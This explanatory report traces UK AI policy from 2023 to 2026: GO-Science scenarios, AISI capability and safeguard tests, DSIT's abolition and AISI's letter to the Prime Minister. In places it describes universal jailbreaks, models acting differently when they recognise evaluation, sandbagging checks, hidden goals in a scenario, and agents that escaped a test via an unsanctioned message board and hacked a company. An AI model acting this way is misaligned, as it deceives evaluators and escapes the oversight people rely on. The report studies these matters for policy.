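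In cybersecurity, the best models of 2025 completed half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from under 9% in late 2023. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years' experience. In early 2023 models had an even chance of completing tasks that would take a human expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025 they had the same chance with tasks that would take an expert over an hour, and the length of tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every eight months.

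Models did much worse at attacks with several stages. The testers built a network with nine targets and reported results for the first three. Models increasingly managed the easiest of these but rarely the other two. This fits the 2023 forecast about automated hacking in Annex B.

In biology, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the institute's open-ended questions. Models first beat them in 2024, and by 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. In one uplift study, non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high with a frontier model as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Models still struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from start to finish.

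The safeguards had improved unevenly. The testers found a "universal jailbreak", one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. This took an expert ten minutes and a public trick with one model, but more than seven hours and a new method with another released six months later. Both tests concerned biological misuse, where companies had put in some of their strongest defences. Other kinds of request were often much easier to get through. Where developers had released a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, users could cheaply remove its trained refusals.

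The institute did not name the models and withheld the details of its riskiest tests, so readers can see the trends but cannot check a particular result. It often had no access to the tools for retraining a model and thought it might be underestimating what models could do. This partly answers a question the taskforce's reports had left open, which was how much access the companies would give. The figures are from 2025, and newer models have gone well beyond them. According to the Government Office for Science, by February 2026 the best models could succeed roughly half the time at software tasks of about 12 hours in tests by METR, a non-profit evaluator.

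### The late publication of the scenarios

The Government Office for Science published a short version of its five scenarios for 2030 in October 2023. The full report has January 2024 on its cover but was not published until 28 April 2025, when DSIT added it as Annex C to the web page for the Bletchley discussion paper. Neither that page nor McLean's foreword to the 2026 edition, which mentions the date, gives a reason for the 15-month delay. The July 2024 general election may have caused some of the delay, but this is a guess, and it would hardly explain all of it.

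The report's evidence was dated by then. The Government Office for Science had described a field led by GPT-4, in which Google's chatbot was still called Bard. In January 2025, Bengio had added a last-minute note to the international report about OpenAI's o3 model. He took its test results as evidence that progress might speed up. The scenarios had dated less because they describe conditions in 2030 and do not depend on any particular model.

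The most useful addition for officials was a set of instructions for stress-testing a policy. A team asks the same questions in each scenario: what would help or hinder the policy, whether it would count as a success in 2030, who would gain or lose, and what the government would have to do differently now. For example, a team could examine a policy of relying on tests before release. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, the tests might work well but do nothing for people who lose their jobs. In the AI "Wild West", there would be too many suppliers to test. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, a model might pass only because it had recognised the test.

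GO-Science itself proposed a similar exercise, in which officials would ask what would happen if the agreed checks failed because nobody could evaluate a very general system across all its uses. The institute later looked for one form of this problem, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about doing this, but a few models had noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. The result is directly relevant to the Knife's Edge scenario, though the institute did not present it that way.

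GO-Science also identified three "low regret" areas, where action would help in any of the scenarios: reducing bias in AI models, improving people's AI skills, and strengthening international cooperation. By the time this was published, Kyle had removed bias from the institute's work. DSIT kept responsibility for bias, so his decision did not go against GO-Science's advice, but the work now lay outside the government's main team of AI researchers.

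### Who used the scenarios

Twenty public bodies knew about the scenarios long before April 2025 because they had contributed to the project's working group, steering group or workshops. They included the Treasury, the Home Office, DSIT and two regulators (the Competition and Markets Authority and the Food Standards Agency). Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, also advised. The taskforce is not listed as a contributor. Contributing to the project does not show that a body changed its policy because of the scenarios.

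The main evidence that the 2023 scenarios were used comes from GO-Science. In June 2026 McLean wrote that they had "been used across government" to stress-test policies, and her office added that they were in regular demand. This is plausible, and departments have little reason to publish the results of internal workshops. But neither the foreword nor the introduction names a department or a policy, so outsiders cannot check the claim against a specific decision. It is also unclear how much of this use took place before the end of 2025. The claim covers only government departments, so it does not show whether Parliament or research bodies used the scenarios.

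Some organisations outside government covered the report when it came out. Burges Salmon's *Policymaking for frontier AI in 2030*, a law firm's summary, credited it to DSIT, much as journalists had confused the papers in 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*, an entry in a database of technology policy, named the right office. These notices show that the report had readers, which is weaker evidence than a citation in a policy document and much weaker than a stress test with a known result.

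Kyle's letter of February 2025 is a better guide to the sources a minister used. He cited Bengio's international report for the point that danger could come from AI models themselves as well as from the people misusing them, although GO-Science had discussed this at length in Annex A. He also listed the institute's partners in government, including the defence laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, but left out GO-Science. Bengio's report was a month old and had experts from 30 countries on its panel, while GO-Science's full scenarios were still unpublished.

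## The joint scenarios and the break-up of DSIT in 2026

On 15 June 2026, GO-Science published its second set of scenarios for 2030, which AISI helped to write. GO-Science led the work, with a project team that included one person from AISI and two from DSIT. Thirteen departments and bodies took part in the workshops, including the Treasury, the Ministry of Defence and AISI. GO-Science had not listed the taskforce as a contributor in 2023, so AISI's involvement in 2026 is the clearest evidence that it worked with the foresight team. One member of staff is still a modest contribution, and the acknowledgements do not show who wrote which passage.

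### What changed since 2023

GO-Science kept most of its earlier framework but increased the number of critical uncertainties from five to six after comments from reviewers. It separated job losses from adoption, because people can use AI widely without it replacing many workers. It also moved limits on computing power and data from the ownership heading to the capability heading. GO-Science renamed "Safety" as "Security" and changed several other titles, saying it wanted to make them clearer. The "Security" heading still covers whether AI systems act as intended and stay under human control.

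| Uncertainty | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Closest 2023 scenario | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | None | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge |

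These scores are hard to compare with those of 2023, because each scale now runs between the lowest and highest outcomes that GO-Science considered plausible from a 2026 starting point. A score of 1 for capability still means systems much better than those of 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means that AI is widely used. GO-Science again gave no probabilities.

Augmented Growth is the new, more favourable scenario. AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030, but people stay involved in most decisions, unemployment is stable and the economy booms. GO-Science left such futures out in 2023 because they seemed to depend on British policies, which the exercise still excludes. Yet in Augmented Growth the EU and the Five Eyes countries, which include Britain, have agreed on shared safety standards. Officials should probably treat that agreement as something the government would have to help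 bring about.

GO-Science made room for it by merging Unpredictable Advanced AI into the Knife's Edge scenario, now called Take-Off. In the 2023 version, the evaluators could not tell whether the leading system was well behaved. In Take-Off, the reader knows that the system picked up hidden goals by accident during training and that the people in charge dismiss the warnings because they are in an arms race. This makes the story clearer but loses the awkward case in which ministers have to act without knowing whether the system is well behaved. A team could recover that case by reading the scenario as the ministers would, since to them the incidents look isolated and the fixes seem to work.

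GO-Science also used stronger language about the worst outcomes. In 2023 it wrote only that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat. One of its key findings in 2026 is that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" unless governments intervene, though "could" covers a wide range of probabilities.

### How test evidence entered the scenarios

The evidence behind the scenarios also includes AISI's research, such as its study of more than 1,000 public tool servers, which are interfaces that let a model use outside software and so act as an agent. AISI sorted the servers into five levels by how much autonomy their tools gave a model. Among those used in finance between December 2024 and July 2025, more and more of the new servers let a model transfer assets or make trades, rather than only read and analyse data.

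GO-Science used this as an early sign of how much freedom people will give to AI, which is part of its adoption scale. The scale runs from organisations that closely restrict AI to those that let it run much of their work. The study points towards the top of the scale, at least in finance, which gives officials a reason not to assume that organisations will stay cautious. But it is closer to market research than to a test of a model. The existence of a public server that can make trades does not show that any bank has connected one to its accounts, and eight months in one industry is weak evidence about 2030.

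The second example concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. GO-Science wrote that open models match closed ones about three months after the closed ones come out, citing a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. In AISI's cyber tests, the lag was four to seven months.

The two figures probably differ because GO-Science was writing about general capability, while AISI's figure covers only hacking. An open model can match a closed one on average and still trail it at hacking, where an attack may take many steps and one mistake can make it fail. The gap also depends on the date of measurement, since the release of one strong open model can suddenly shorten it.

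Which figure matters depends on the policy. In Open Frontier, criminals and hostile states use open models with the safeguards removed. A team planning for that would want the cyber figure, because it is roughly how long defenders have between a closed model showing a dangerous skill and anyone being able to download an open model with the same skill. GO-Science said that three months matters in the race between AI companies but is almost nothing for society at large. Seven months would also be a short time for a council that has to replace old software.

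### The health department's version

GO-Science had not named any department in its claims about how its 2023 scenarios were used. The 2026 edition includes a case study by two officials at the Department of Health and Social Care, who explain how they adapted the scenarios to health and care.

The officials began by fixing one of the uncertainties. They assumed that AI would be highly capable, on the ground that the question for the health service was how Britain would use and govern advanced AI, and not whether it would exist. They then gave four of the other uncertainties a narrower meaning:

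- access became whether the system has the infrastructure to use AI at scale, and whom it would then depend on
- security became whether rules can manage the risks without making Britain less competitive
- adoption became how deeply AI is built into care, and whether that leaves the service locked in to one supplier
- global cooperation became whether Britain builds or buys its AI, and how much say it has over international standards

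This list does not include labour displacement, though the officials later examined effects on the workforce. Their concept of security also differs considerably from GO-Science's, which is mainly about whether AI stays under control and how far criminals can exploit it.

The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off because all three assume advanced AI. It extended each scenario further into the future and compared them using the same questions about patients, staff, fairness and the health and care systems. Officials then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to find out whether the scenarios were credible and what was missing from them. The officials coded the anonymised transcripts by theme and revised the scenarios.

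This is careful work, and it is much better evidence of use than a general statement that departments like the scenarios. But the department left out Slow Burn, the scenario in which AI turns out to be slow or unpopular and public opposition deters some of its uses in healthcare. A hospital plan that relies on AI to save staff time would be most exposed in that scenario.

The officials wrote in the case study that they wanted to stress-test current strategies and find where they fail, but they did not name a strategy, describe a failure or report that anyone had changed a plan or a budget. The case study therefore shows that a department used the method, but not whether the method made a difference.

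### The slowest scenario

Slow Burn is the scenario for people who expect the excitement about AI to fade. Progress slows after 2028, and in 2030 AI still struggles to produce novel insights or complete open-ended tasks. Even so, it writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in fields where a computer can check the answer. GO-Science gives software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as examples, and adds mathematics only in the faster scenarios.

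The Government Office for Science attributed this division to how models are trained. Developers can train a model more effectively on tasks where a computer can mark its answers, because the model gets reliable feedback on a huge number of attempts. Thinking up a hypothesis or designing an experiment offers no such feedback, and gains in mathematics and coding may not carry over to these tasks. But GO-Science also saw early signs of progress on original insights, so the assumption that AI will still struggle with them in 2030 looks like the weakest part of the scenario.

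The evidence for Slow Burn is stronger on adoption. GO-Science cited evidence from Anthropic that people use AI for only a fraction of what it could do, and the scenario supposes that legal worries, unreliable systems and public opposition keep use limited. Fast progress in 2026 does not rule out the scenario, since its slowdown comes only after 2028. If AI became good at open-ended work sooner than GO-Science supposed, a team could still use the scenario by rewriting the passage on capability.

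### DSIT broken up

About five weeks later, in July 2026, Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and abolished DSIT, the department that had housed all this work. Its responsibilities went to the Cabinet Office, an expanded business department and the culture department, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet dated 22 July, lists the main moves. AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. Telecoms, online safety and the government's digital service went to the culture department, and science and innovation went to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

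Burnham also created an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to direct and carry out AI strategy. Despite the similar name, it is unrelated to the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023, and testing models is not its job. Its chair, Lord Vallance, was GCSA until 2023 and had most recently been a science minister in DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister, while the taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who attends Cabinet.

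GO-Science does not appear in the fact sheet. In August the chair of the Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, complained that ministers had still not confirmed where DSIT's teams would go, according to Civil Service World's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). On 8 September three ministers wrote to the committee about the changes, according to its *Machinery of government changes* (2026). The best public guide to GO-Science's position is its GOV.UK record, which by August listed it as part of the new business department.

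Parliament's science committee no longer had a department to scrutinise, and its official remit went back to covering GO-Science alone, as the Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported. The committee had the same remit before 2023, while GO-Science was also part of a business department. At the start of December, the government web page where AISI published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) still described the institute as part of DSIT.

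The break-up matters for the foresight work mainly because GO-Science no longer shares a department with the testers or the people who write AI strategy. A joint team like the one behind the June scenarios would now have to include staff from more than one department. That need not be a serious obstacle, since a dozen other departments and bodies attended the workshops. The taskforce also reports to the Cabinet Secretary, as does the GCSA if that arrangement is unchanged. Vallance knows better than almost anyone what GO-Science can do, but he chairs a different body, and the announcement gives GO-Science no part in its work.

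### The case for and against

Ministers argued that technology is not a separate sector and that its functions belong in the departments where they can have most effect. The business department could support an idea from basic research through to a growing company. For AI, they wanted a unit with a direct line to the Prime Minister, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, which Vallance is known for leading during the pandemic. The comparison is a little too favourable to the plan, because the Vaccine Taskforce had one product to obtain, while the AI Taskforce is supposed to improve public services and raise growth across the country.

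A former ministerial adviser quoted in Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) also saw the closure as an opportunity, and as a sign that the government wanted a "fresh start" on science funding.

Onwurah's main objection, reported in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026), was that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give it enough attention. Paul Nurse, president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, was more conciliatory. In the Royal Society's *Changes to government science department*, he credited Burnham with understanding the power of science, but insisted that science must be "in no way a junior partner" in the new department. Nurse was one of six witnesses whom Onwurah's committee called on 15 September to discuss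 the effects of splitting DSIT's work. The others came from think tanks and groups representing researchers and start-ups.

The worry about science has some support. Burnham also abolished the Cabinet committee on digital and technology, and Research Agenda pointed out that no Cabinet committee now has a specific brief for science or technology. AI, by contrast, has a minister at the Cabinet table and a taskforce next to the Prime Minister's office. Since GO-Science advises on both, the break-up may have moved it further from decisions on AI, the subject on which it had just done its most collaborative work.

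AISI moved closer to power, but it now sits alongside people with a strong interest in spreading AI quickly. The taskforce's remit is growth and better public services, so bad test results could be unwelcome. AISI had the same problem in DSIT, which also promoted AI. In September the government appointed Jade Leung, formerly AISI's chief technology officer, as both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Her dual role gives AISI a voice in the taskforce, but it also ties the institute more closely to the people whose plans its findings might upset.

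### The institute's role and its letter to the Prime Minister

Over the autumn, MPs began to ask whether voluntary testing was enough. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In her letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah cited the incident and asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, made a similar enquiry, and Narayan (2026) replied cautiously on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration.

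Taylor (2026) observed in October, in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, that AISI was in a delicate position. It kept Britain informed about what American and Chinese developers were building while calls for regulation grew louder. A company might be less open with a tester that could use the results to block a launch, but a tester without powers depends on others to act on its warnings.

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. He read out two passages to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far it would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement.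 They concluded that on the current course AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though they remained "highly uncertain". *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that they also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

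Burnham went further than the passages he had quoted, telling the MPs that the prospect of AI improving itself appeared to have come "a lot closer in recent months". He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Reports can also increase because victims have become better at recognising AI's part in an attack.

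Burnham then set out four principles for Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. People must be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories. AI should serve the public good, with powerful models kept away from people who would misuse them. The third principle would give outside testers a stronger position than AISI has had under voluntary agreements, but he presented all four as the start of a conversation, not as legislation.

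AISI's influence on this statement is unusually easy to see, since the Prime Minister quoted the institute and published its letter the same afternoon. The letter can hardly have been the only cause, because it arrived on a Sunday, the day before Burnham spoke, and he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. He said that conversations with AI companies and other leaders had also prompted his intervention. GO-Science had described a similar danger in June, in a scenario in which automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement from 2029. However, AI researchers had discussed the idea for years, so the resemblance does not show that the scenario had reached the Prime Minister.
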